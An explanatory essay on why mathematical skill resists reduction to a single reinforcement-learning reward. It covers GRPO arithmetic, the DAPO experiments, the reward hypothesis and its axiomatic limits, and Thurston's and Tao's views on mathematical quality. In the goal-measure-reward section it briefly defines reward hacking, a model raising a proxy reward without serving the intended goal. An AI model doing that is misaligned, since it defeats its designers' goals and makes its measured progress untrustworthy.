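# Scoring open-ended skill: why mathematics is hard to reduce to a single reward

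## Rewards, performance measures and mathematics as a test case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system produces an output, a program or a person gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use reinforcement learning to improve their models' multi-step reasoning. In much of the published work on this, the models are trained on mathematics problems.

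Training a model with a numerical reward can only work as well as the reward measures the intended skill. In a game, the rules supply the reward. For an open-ended skill, nobody can list the tasks or the standards of success in advance, so nobody can fully specify the reward. Mathematics falls between these cases. Calculations and proofs are either correct or incorrect, but mathematicians value some correct theorems far more than others and have no agreed formula for the difference. Anyone who wants to train a model to be good at mathematics therefore has to decide what reward, if any, should represent that skill.

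### From a reward to a change in the model

The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of the field by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), a language model uses the prompt and the text it has produced so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's internal parameters.

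An outcome reward gives a response one number for its final result, after the last token, and zero after every other token. A process reward gives a number at the end of each reasoning step. In both cases, the training objective adds up each response's rewards into a single total, and the algorithm is designed to raise the average of that total.

Why a single number? For each output the algorithm has to settle whether to make it more or less likely, and by how much. A real number answers both questions at once, through its sign and its size. Suppose a judge gave one proof 9 for rigor and 3 for clarity, and another proof 5 and 8. The algorithm could do nothing with these marks until someone decided how much clarity is worth a point of rigor. (Whether such an exchange rate exists for every goal is a question with its own theorems.)

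In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments, and in RLAIF it comes from another AI model's judgments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer. Pan and colleagues observe that these methods differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm that uses it.

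### One update, worked through

The most common algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced alongside a mathematics model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it "the workhorse" for improving reasoning, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for a newer method. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average reward from the model's several attempts at the same question.

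Each attempt then receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group.

Take eight attempts at one problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct attempts lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the average squared deviation is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. A correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73. A wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size of eight. Dividing by seven, as some statistical software does, would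 give a standard deviation of 0.463 and slightly smaller advantages.)

Every token in a correct attempt now has a value of +1.73, and every token in a wrong attempt has −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with positive values and lowers the probability of those with negative values, in proportion to the values. It also limits how far one round of updates can go. With the usual limit of 20 percent, there is no further benefit to raising a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012. Many versions add a penalty, called the KL term, for drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

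The advantages do not depend on the scale of the reward. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would change the mean to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.866 but leave the advantages the same. A correct attempt gets a much larger advantage when correct attempts are rare. If only one attempt in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct attempt if seven had been correct.

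The reward also doesn't reflect how a correct attempt reached its answer. If a correct attempt contained a blunder and recovered by luck, the blunder gets +1.73 too. If one of the two correct attempts was a neat three-line argument and the other a page of brute calculation, they get the same credit. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as indifference to how the model spreads its probability among correct responses.

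Now suppose all eight attempts are correct. The mean is 1, so every advantage is zero. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and every advantage is again zero. The rewards therefore affect the update only when a group contains both correct and wrong attempts. Otherwise, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the KL term updates the model.

In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong found that the share of problems with all-correct groups kept growing during training, so each batch contained less and less to learn from. They responded by discarding uniform groups and sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. When they added this step, the last in a series of changes, their model's score on a competition test rose from 42 to 50 percent.

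*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this remedy discards the hardest problems along with the easiest and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. If a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92 percent of the time, and all sixteen in a larger group about 85 percent. For a research problem that the model has practically no chance of solving, a right-or-wrong reward gives no direction, however good the checker is.

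### Goal, measure and reward

The DAPO experiment is useful for distinguishing the intended goal, the performance measure and the reward, which people often confuse. The intended goal is what the designers want from the system, whether or not anyone can write it down. The performance measure is the number they use to evaluate the system. The reward is the number the training algorithm optimizes. A proxy reward is a computable reward that stands in for the intended goal.

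The DAPO team wanted a model that reasons well about mathematics. They measured its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, averaged over 32 runs through the test. In training, a response received a reward of +1 if its final answer matched the stored one and −1 if it didn't, with a further penalty for length that began beyond 16,384 tokens and grew steadily to a full point at 20,480.

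The team even changed the problems to suit the reward. Programs are bad at recognizing that two formulas are equal, so they selected and converted problems until every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, they had a language model rewrite the question to ask for a + b + c. The sum has little mathematical interest, but a program can check it without error. *Learning from Hard Prompts* also used the resulting set of 17,000 problems.

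The length penalty has a similar origin, since generation has to stop at some point. The team saw that penalizing responses for reaching the length limit could punish sound reasoning. When they ignored such responses in training, the AIME score rose from 30 to 36 percent, even though the length penalty has nothing to do with mathematical quality.

Measures can also disagree with each other. In 2024 the DeepSeekMath team tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, on a set of grade-school word problems and a set of competition problems. Maj@K measures how often the most common answer among K attempts is right, and Pass@K measures how often at least one of the K attempts is right. Training raised Maj@K but left Pass@K unchanged. The team interpreted this to mean that the model had become more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, but had not gained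 fundamental ability. This was one small model, and later training runs may behave differently. But in this case, whether the model got better at mathematics depended on the measure, and choosing between the two measures requires a view about the goal.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people make it a target. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. The DAPO team said that concern about reward hacking led it to use a fixed rule instead of a reward model, which is trained on judgments to predict a score.

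### Chess has a score and mathematics has activities

In chess, the goal, the performance measure and the reward nearly coincide. The players want to win, the rules determine who has won, and a designer can use the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) as both the measure and the program's reward. If the designer instead rewards capturing pieces, the program may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The correction is obvious, because the true score is already available.

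Mathematics has no rule that announces the result. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, divide research into discovering patterns, proving theorems and constructing counterexamples, each feeding the others. Discovery in their account includes proposing new concepts as well as conjectures. A fuller list would add solving set problems, explaining results to other people, and choosing what to work on. These activities differ a great deal in how far a program can check them:

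| Activity | Is there an automatic check? | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solving a problem with a known answer | Yes, by comparison with the answer | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language | Whether the theorem matters and the proof enlightens |
| Building a counterexample | Often, by testing the object against the claim | Whether the claim was worth refuting |
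| Conjecturing | In part, by testing particular cases | Whether it is true in general, and whether it is interesting |
| Defining a concept | Only that the definition is well formed | Whether the concept is useful |
| Explaining | No | Whether a reader understands |
| Choosing problems | No | Whether the work leads anywhere |

For proofs, a proof assistant, software such as Lean, checks every step of a formal proof. Searches for counterexamples can use a graded reward rather than just right or wrong. Chen and Jiang explain that when researchers use reinforcement learning to look for a graph (a network of points and lines) that breaks a conjectured inequality, the main reward is the amount by which the graph violates it, so a near miss can score better than an attempt that is far off. The designers then add terms by hand, such as a bonus for keeping the graph connected and a penalty for excessive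 complexity. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the number of multiplications is a natural score.

All the reliable checks require a precisely stated question. They are little help in choosing which question to ask, and they don't measure whether the answer improves anyone's understanding. A reward built from them covers a real part of mathematics, probably the part that exams test best.

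### Why mathematics is the test case

Mathematics nonetheless has firmer standards of correctness than almost any other open-ended skill. Two competent readers can usually settle a disagreement about a proof by going through it line by line, whereas they may never agree on the merits of an essay. *Writing-Zero* (2025) treats writing as a "non-verifiable" task in its title. These firmer standards make mathematics a favorable case for reducing a skill to one reward. If the reduction fails here because the checkable part leaves out too much, it should work even less well in scientific research, writing or management, where the checkable part is smaller.

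But mathematical work is hard to judge even with firm standards. DeepSeekMath estimates that about 20 percent of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked individual steps of solutions.

The inference from mathematics to other fields also has limits. Difficulty in mathematics can suggest difficulty elsewhere, but a reward that works for mathematics might depend on checks that other fields lack. Some difficulties could also be peculiar to mathematics. A company's profits and a bridge's ability to stand are crude but independent signs of success. Much of pure mathematics has no such outside test, and its value depends largely on the judgment of other mathematicians. The comparison is therefore stronger for problems of correctness than for problems of worth.

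Researchers and mathematicians disagree about whether a suitable number exists, and those who want one disagree about where it should come from. The main positions are these:

- A single reward can, in principle, express any goal, including excellence in mathematics.
- Good mathematics has many qualities and no single scale on which to rank them.
- The reward should be a correct final answer, because a program can check it cheaply and on a large scale.
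- The reward should be a proof that a proof assistant accepts, because that checks the reasoning as well as the result.
- The reward should come from judges, human or machine, whose verdicts a model can learn to predict or who score work against a list of weighted criteria.
- The reward should track how interesting a piece of mathematics is, a view that *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) takes up.

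## The case that one number can express any goal

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed what researchers now call the reward hypothesis. As Taha quotes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single real number. The rewards add up over time, and "expected" means that the total is averaged over the chance events that affect it. If the hypothesis is true, any person's goal of good mathematics corresponds to some number that a training algorithm could in principle raise.

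In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, go further than the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether a reward can express a goal. They argue that an agent (a system that acts in an environment) will develop the abilities we call intelligence as it maximizes a reward, and that many different rewards would lead to this result.

### Simple rewards in rich environments

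One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To earn it in a real forest, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember where they are and bluff rivals who might steal them. Nobody needs to reward perception, planning or memory separately, because the environment makes each of them useful. Even an odd reward might work. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation.

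They also point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its reward in Go was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these from one reward, along with skills that nobody had formalized well, such as balancing influence against territory.

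Applied to mathematics, the argument would be that a system rewarded only for proving hard theorems may also have to form conjectures, because a good conjecture makes a useful lemma, and define concepts, because a good concept shortens many proofs. Explanation is harder to get this way, because a system that works alone with a proof assistant has little use for it, though a system that depends on human collaborators might find it useful.

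Critics complained about the evidence for Silver and colleagues' claim. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the claim as so vague that it is almost meaningless. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximization explains knowledge, perception, language and several other abilities on the original list. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning fails in some environments. This matters for research problems, where GRPO stops learning if every attempt fails.

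There is also a gap between ability and direction. If almost any reward brings out general intelligence, the pebble collector may be as intelligent as anyone could want, and it still collects pebbles. Someone who wants good mathematics needs the right reward. (Whether a trained system adopts its reward as a goal of its own is a separate question.)

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) return to the argument and consider how to direct the reward toward a user's goal. They suggest that a neural network could take an agent's interactions with its user and environment as input and output a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct the network over time. They say this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

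They mainly add that the number should come from grounded rewards, which measure what an action led to, rather than from "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates the action without seeing its consequences. They argue that an expert's ratings limit the system because it cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. Their mathematical example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

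A proof assistant can provide a grounded reward for a theorem's correctness, but not for its worth. Silver and Sutton count people as part of the environment, so in their account a diner's report on a cake is grounded, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe. By the same logic, a referee's first impression of a lemma would not be a grounded reward, but a mathematician's report that the lemma helped her finish a proof would be, though that help can take decades to arrive.

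### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (records of what an agent observed and did) and over gambles that lead to different histories with given probabilities. Gambles are needed because choosing between two policies means choosing between two sets of probabilities.

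Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference counts as a judgment. Having no view at all on how two things compare does not.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third thing leaves the preference alone. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for a banana or chocolate, however biased the coin.
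- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p at which a gamble that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if a utility function represents those preferences. Such a function assigns a real number to every history, and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. Only the function's zero point and unit can be chosen freely, as with temperature scales.

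A utility function can be turned into a reward. If u(h) is the utility of a history h, the reward for each step can be the change in u. Over a history that grows from h₀ to h₁ to h₂, the rewards are u(h₁) − u(h₀) and u(h₂) − u(h₁). The u(h₁) terms cancel, leaving a total of u(h₂) − u(h₀), so an agent that maximizes its total reward also maximizes utility. But each reward can depend on the entire history so far, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

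Researchers usually prefer a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about time. Put the same step t in front of two histories. The extra step may weaken the preference between them, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, or leave it as strong as before, but it may not reverse it. (Talk of strength needs no numbers. A beats B by as much as C beats D if the person is indifferent between an even gamble on A or D and an even gamble on B or C.)

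Their theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ give

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t·h is the history h with the step t in front. The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The reward hypothesis, in this Markov form, therefore holds for goals that meet the five conditions and fails for all others.

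### Goals that need a memory

Goals in mathematics can easily violate the condition on time. Suppose a system proves an important open theorem in history A and a minor lemma in history B. Most people would prefer A. But if the step "prove the important theorem" is added to the start of both, A contains the same theorem twice while B contains the theorem and the lemma, so most people would prefer B. Any goal that gives enough weight to novelty will reverse the preference in this way.

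*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already given small examples with a similar structure. One has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies are acceptable, since the agent can start with either action. For both to be optimal, both actions have to be optimal in both states. But then using the same action in both states is also optimal, so the reward doesn't express the task.

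A mathematical version would be a rule that a paper may use either of two notations but must use the same one in every section. A reward that scores each section in isolation can't express this rule.

Tasks that no Markov reward can capture are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues tested many settings, sampling 200 random tasks in each, where a task is a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward that made exactly the acceptable policies optimal.

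A longer memory removes this kind of limit. If the state records which action the agent used before, the reward can favor the other one. Rewarding novelty would require a state that lists the theorems already proved. When a language model writes a proof, its state consists of the prompt and everything it has written so far, so an outcome reward can depend on that whole text and penalize a change of notation. The reward can't depend on whether the theorem is new unless the designer also supplies a record of the literature.

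Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to rewards that a designer computes from her own observations, which may include more than the agent observes.

### A judge who puts truth before elegance

Memory does not help with a goal that violates continuity. Suppose a judge of proofs holds that no gain in elegance justifies any added risk of a false theorem. Let A be a true theorem with an elegant proof, B a true theorem with a plain proof, and C a false theorem. She prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. No such p exists, because she prefers B if the gamble carries any risk of C and prefers the gamble if it carries none.

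At p = 0.99 she takes B, because the gamble carries a 1 percent risk of falsehood. At p = 0.999999 she still takes B. At p = 1 the gamble is simply A, which she prefers to B. No value of p makes her indifferent between the gamble and B.

Any attempt to write down her utilities fails in the same way. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then u(B) has to be below 1, say 0.99. But a gamble with a 99.5 percent chance of A and a 0.5 percent chance of C has an average utility of 0.995, which is higher than u(B), even though she refuses the gamble. Raising u(B) to 0.999999 leaves the same problem for gambles with a smaller chance of C, and raising it to 1 means the utilities no longer reflect her preference for elegance.

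No real-valued score could rank her gambles, even one that doesn't average utilities. At every level of risk below certainty of error, she prefers elegant to plain, so the scores for that level would have to span an interval of nonzero width. She also prefers any gamble with less risk to any gamble with more, so the intervals for different levels couldn't overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more levels of risk between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

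Two numbers can represent her preferences: the probability of truth, and elegance, which only breaks ties. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 to get utilities with several dimensions.

A designer could approximate her with a large weight on truth. If a true theorem earns 999,999 points and an elegant proof earns 1 more, the break-even risk is one in a million. In practice, the training algorithm may not preserve that ratio. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group are correct and two are elegant, the 999,999 points cancel when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The elegant attempts get an advantage of +1.73, the same as two correct attempts get when the other six are wrong.

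An obvious reply to this example is that practising mathematicians accept small risks of error. They cite theorems whose proofs they haven't checked, and they publish arguments that another month of checking would make slightly more reliable. Someone who takes these risks to save time is trading truth against something else, and her preferences may well satisfy continuity.

This reply isn't conclusive, since what people do under time pressure may differ from what they think good mathematics requires. Bowling and colleagues draw a similar distinction when discussing psychologists' evidence of irrational choices, arguing that stating a goal is separate from pursuing it. Still, few judges would reject a beautiful proof over a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk of error. For most people, "truth comes first" probably means that truth has a very large weight.

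### Caps, weakest marks and risk

A more relaxed judge tolerates an error rate of up to 1 percent and, within that limit, wants as much elegance as possible. Method X is elegant but produces a false theorem 2 percent of the time. Method Y is plain but never produces one, so she must choose Y over X. Her preference reverses if each option is mixed half and half with Y. Mixing Y with itself changes nothing, while mixing X with Y gives an error rate of exactly 1 percent and more elegance than Y alone, so she prefers the mixture containing X, which violates independence.

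Suppose we try to build a reward for her by giving X one point for elegance and subtracting a penalty for each false theorem. X has the highest average reward if the penalty is below 50 points, and Y does if it is above 50. At exactly 50, X, Y and all their mixtures have the same average reward. No penalty makes the half-and-half mixture she wants the only best choice.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that constrained goals don't always fit their notion of a goal. But it is ordinary to want a cap on errors, and a definition of "goal" that excludes it makes the hypothesis easier to defend but somewhat less interesting.

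Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, studied agents with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their average totals on each. They proved that a single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict orders of priority, caps, and rules that rank a policy by the reward on which it does worst.

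The weakest-measure rule shows why. Suppose systems P, Q and R have these average marks:

| System | Rigor | Clarity | Weaker mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin toss between P and Q | 6 | 6 | 6 |

R ranks above both P and Q but below a coin toss between them. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the coin toss's average reward is halfway between the average rewards of P and Q.

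The same rule causes no problem if the judge applies it to each proof separately, because the lower of a proof's two marks is a single number that an outcome reward can use directly. Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to rules about a policy's averages, which matter when the goal concerns a system's overall record, such as its error rate.

They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others affects the result. If only the best policy mattered, the question would be nearly trivial, because some Markov reward makes any given policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state.

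Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model such caution by averaging a function that flattens out as the reward grows, such as the square root, which gives 2.24 for the sure reward and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards can't express this kind of caution about the total. A longer memory does help here, because a reward given at the end can be the square root of everything earned so far. They find similar limits for tasks that depend on what an agent could have done, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

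### One reward or several

Silver and colleagues described learning with several objectives, or with aversion to risk, as specialized problems, and preferred the general problem of maximizing cumulative reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew and colleagues establish that Silver and colleagues mean a scalar reward, then dispute that maximizing one is the more general approach. Skalse and Abate's later theorem supports this objection. A single reward is also a list of rewards with one entry, so the problem with several rewards looks like the general one.

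Bowling and colleagues accept that several Markov rewards can express goals that one can't, but they answer that any such goal violates at least one of their conditions. The dispute is then about whether a person who rejects continuity or independence has a legitimate goal or a confused one. Mathematics can't settle that. Abel, who worked on both *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, has not treated the matter as closed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

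A designer who uses several rewards still has to choose a rule for combining them at each update. The advantage is that the rule can be a cap or an order of priority as well as a weighted sum.

### Whether a reward exists and whether anyone can write it

Even when a goal meets all five conditions, the theorems don't solve the practical problem of determining the preferences. They assume a complete set of preferences and show that a reward matching them exists.

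Abel and colleagues similarly separate deciding what the task is, which comes first, from expressing it as a reward. In their account, Alice has a task in mind and Bob is the agent who has to learn it. They provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward for the task or report that none exists. But Alice has to supply the acceptable policies, or a ranking, together with a full description of a finite environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward that works in all of them.

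To construct utilities for a thousand theorems, with the best set at 1 and the worst at 0, someone would have to state a break-even probability for each of the other 998. For example, a number theorist would have to give the odds at which they would swap the law of quadratic reciprocity for a gamble between Fermat's Last Theorem and a routine identity. Few people could give an answer they would stand by a week later, and the finished list would not cover theorems that nobody has thought of yet.

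In the extreme case, the reward is 1 for doing whatever the best possible mathematician would do next, and 0 for anything else. A system that maximized this single number would be superb at mathematics, but the designer would already have to know what that mathematician would do in order to write the reward down.

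## The case that good mathematics has no single scale

Fields medalists William Thurston and Terence Tao have both written about what mathematicians are trying to achieve. Thurston thought that they produce human understanding. Tao listed 21 qualities that can make mathematics good and found no obvious order among them. Both accepted that some mathematics is better than other mathematics, but doubted that theorem counts or any other single measure in use captures the difference.

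### Understanding as the product

Thurston wrote *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had proposed separate recognized roles for speculating and proving. He objected that they had projected mathematics onto a one-dimensional scale from speculation to rigor. They had cited some of his own research as an example, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget he was defending it.

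Thurston says mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. They are not trying to meet an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He gives the example of the four-color theorem. Four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this with a massive computer calculation. Their proof was controversial. Thurston thinks that few people doubted the theorem, but that people still wanted to understand why it was true.

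Thurston's account of understanding makes it very hard to score with a single number, even though it sounds like a single goal. He lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed and the best linear approximation near a point, and says there is no reason for the list to stop. A reader can have some of these and lack others. It also matters who the reader is. When he presented his work on three-dimensional spaces at a 1980 workshop, some parts of a proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and the reverse was true of other parts. Anyone scoring that proof for clarity would first have to choose an audience.

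Thurston also describes how proving theorems quickly seems to have damaged a field. Early in his career he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers, and proved major theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it. He doesn't think he had exhausted it. He blames his papers, which assumed background few readers had, and a system of credit in which other mathematicians needed to prove theorems of their own. This is one person's memory of one field, and people leave fields for other reasons too. Still, those years would have scored well under a reward for important theorems.

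Jaffe and Quinn agreed in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but they thought he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the published record. Thurston had said explicitly that he did not want to weaken the standard of proof. All three wanted careful proofs, but they disagreed about whether a careful proof is the goal or a means to it.

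### Twenty-one qualities and no order

As a student, Tao imagined that a council of greybeards handed out problems for everyone to work on, and he was shocked to learn that no central authority existed, as he recalled in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?*. Tao's *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists 21 ways mathematics can be good and ends the list with "etc., etc." Rigor is one entry. Others include solving a major problem, developing a technique, unifying a body of results, explaining a subject well, posing fruitful conjectures and having the taste to pick a worthwhile goal.

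He concludes that mathematical quality is high-dimensional and "lacks an obvious canonical total ordering". A total ordering puts any two items in order, as a numerical score does.

Mathematicians weigh the qualities of good mathematics differently, partly because fields need different things. A new field may benefit most from conjectures and experiments, and a mature one from systematic theory. A field cluttered with results may need a framework to organize them. On this account, the right weights change as a field develops, so a reward with fixed weights would go out of date, possibly because of the work it had encouraged.

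Tao also imagines five fields in which mathematicians pursue one or two qualities at the expense of the rest. In one, they keep generalizing results without direction. In another, they make more and more conjectures that nobody can prove. In the others, they solve unrelated problems by ad hoc methods, recast old results in ever more technical language, or polish the proofs of classical theorems. He admits he is exaggerating, but each field looks productive in the short term while it loses relevance and young recruits.

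*Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) reads the list as a logical "or", so mathematics is good if it has at least one of the qualities. This rule can't rank two good papers. If it were the reward, nearly every competent paper would score 1, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group with equal rewards.

Tao observes that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others, and he tentatively conjectures that a single, universal notion of quality lies behind them all. His main example is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small that share, contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length.

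Endre Szemerédi's proof was hard to follow, and it didn't give the better numerical bounds that had partly motivated the problem. But it introduced the regularity lemma, a way to approximate very large graphs by simpler models. Other mathematicians later used the lemma in many unexpected places. Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof using dynamical systems. He and his collaborators extended the method to many related theorems, some of which had no elementary proof when Tao wrote.

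If Tao's conjecture is right, a single scale exists, but a referee reading Szemerédi's manuscript when it was new could hardly have used it, because so much of the proof's value came from later work by other people. Tao says that many of the qualities of good mathematics are difficult to measure precisely except with hindsight.

### How mathematicians rate proofs

Thurston and Tao were writing from their own experience. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, used methods from social psychology to investigate what mathematicians mean when they call a proof "deep", "elegant" or "beautiful". They found that appraisals vary on four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost entirely unrelated, contrary to the classical view that a beautiful proof is a simple one. So although a program can easily measure a proof's length, a reward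 for short proofs probably wouldn't favor beautiful ones.

A designer could combine the four dimensions into a single scale by scoring each one and adding up the scores, but the total may depend on who does the scoring. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to assess the same proof on all four dimensions and found widespread disagreement on every one. The disagreement about precision may be the most surprising, but two readers can agree that a proof is valid and still disagree about how precisely it is written. The study used only one proof, and another might have divided readers less.

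Some mathematicians believe that judgments of beauty are correct or incorrect. Sa, a researcher at Loughborough University, puts G. H. Hardy and Paul Erdős in this group and observes that its members tend to assume mathematicians agree about beauty. These results challenge that assumption, but they don't refute the belief itself, because some raters could be wrong. The disagreement does mean a designer can't find the correct score by asking one expert.

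Ratings may also depend on how well the reader followed the proof. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, found a moderate association between how well undergraduates said they understood a proof and how they rated its aesthetics. Students are not research mathematicians, and the association doesn't show which caused which. But an aesthetic score could partly be a measure of the person giving it. (Judgments of how interesting a piece of mathematics is seem to be more widely shared.)

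### Three manuscripts and three referees

Even if everyone agreed on the score for each quality, they could still disagree about the overall order. Suppose an editor has three manuscripts. A is a fully checked argument that is hard to read, B introduces a new method but leaves gaps, and C explains a result beautifully using known methods. Everyone accepts these marks out of ten:

| Manuscript | Certainty | New technique | Clarity |
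| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 9 |

To get one number per manuscript, the editor has to give each quality a weight. Here are three choices, each of which puts 60 percent of the weight on one quality and 20 percent on each of the other two:

| Quality with 60 percent of the weight | A | B | C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty | 7.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | A, C, B |
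| New technique | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.4 | B, A, C |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.2 | C, B, A |

Each manuscript comes first once and last once. If one of them had the highest mark for every quality, it would come first whatever the weights. But good papers often have different strengths, so their ranking can depend on the weights.

In training, the weight given to each quality would affect what the model learns. If the three manuscripts were attempts in a GRPO group, B would get an advantage of −1.18 with most of the weight on certainty and +1.38 with most of the weight on technique. The algorithm would make B less likely in the first case and more likely in the second, although the judgments of its individual qualities would be the same in both.

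Suppose the editor leaves the decision to three referees, each of whom uses one row of the table. A beats C by two votes to one, because the certainty referee and the technique referee both prefer it. C beats B by the same margin, with the votes of the certainty and clarity referees, and B beats A with the votes of the technique and clarity referees. The winner therefore depends on the order of voting. If the panel compares A with C and then puts the winner against B, B wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins.

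Each referee's own ranking is transitive, but the panel's majority preferences aren't, so no score can represent them.

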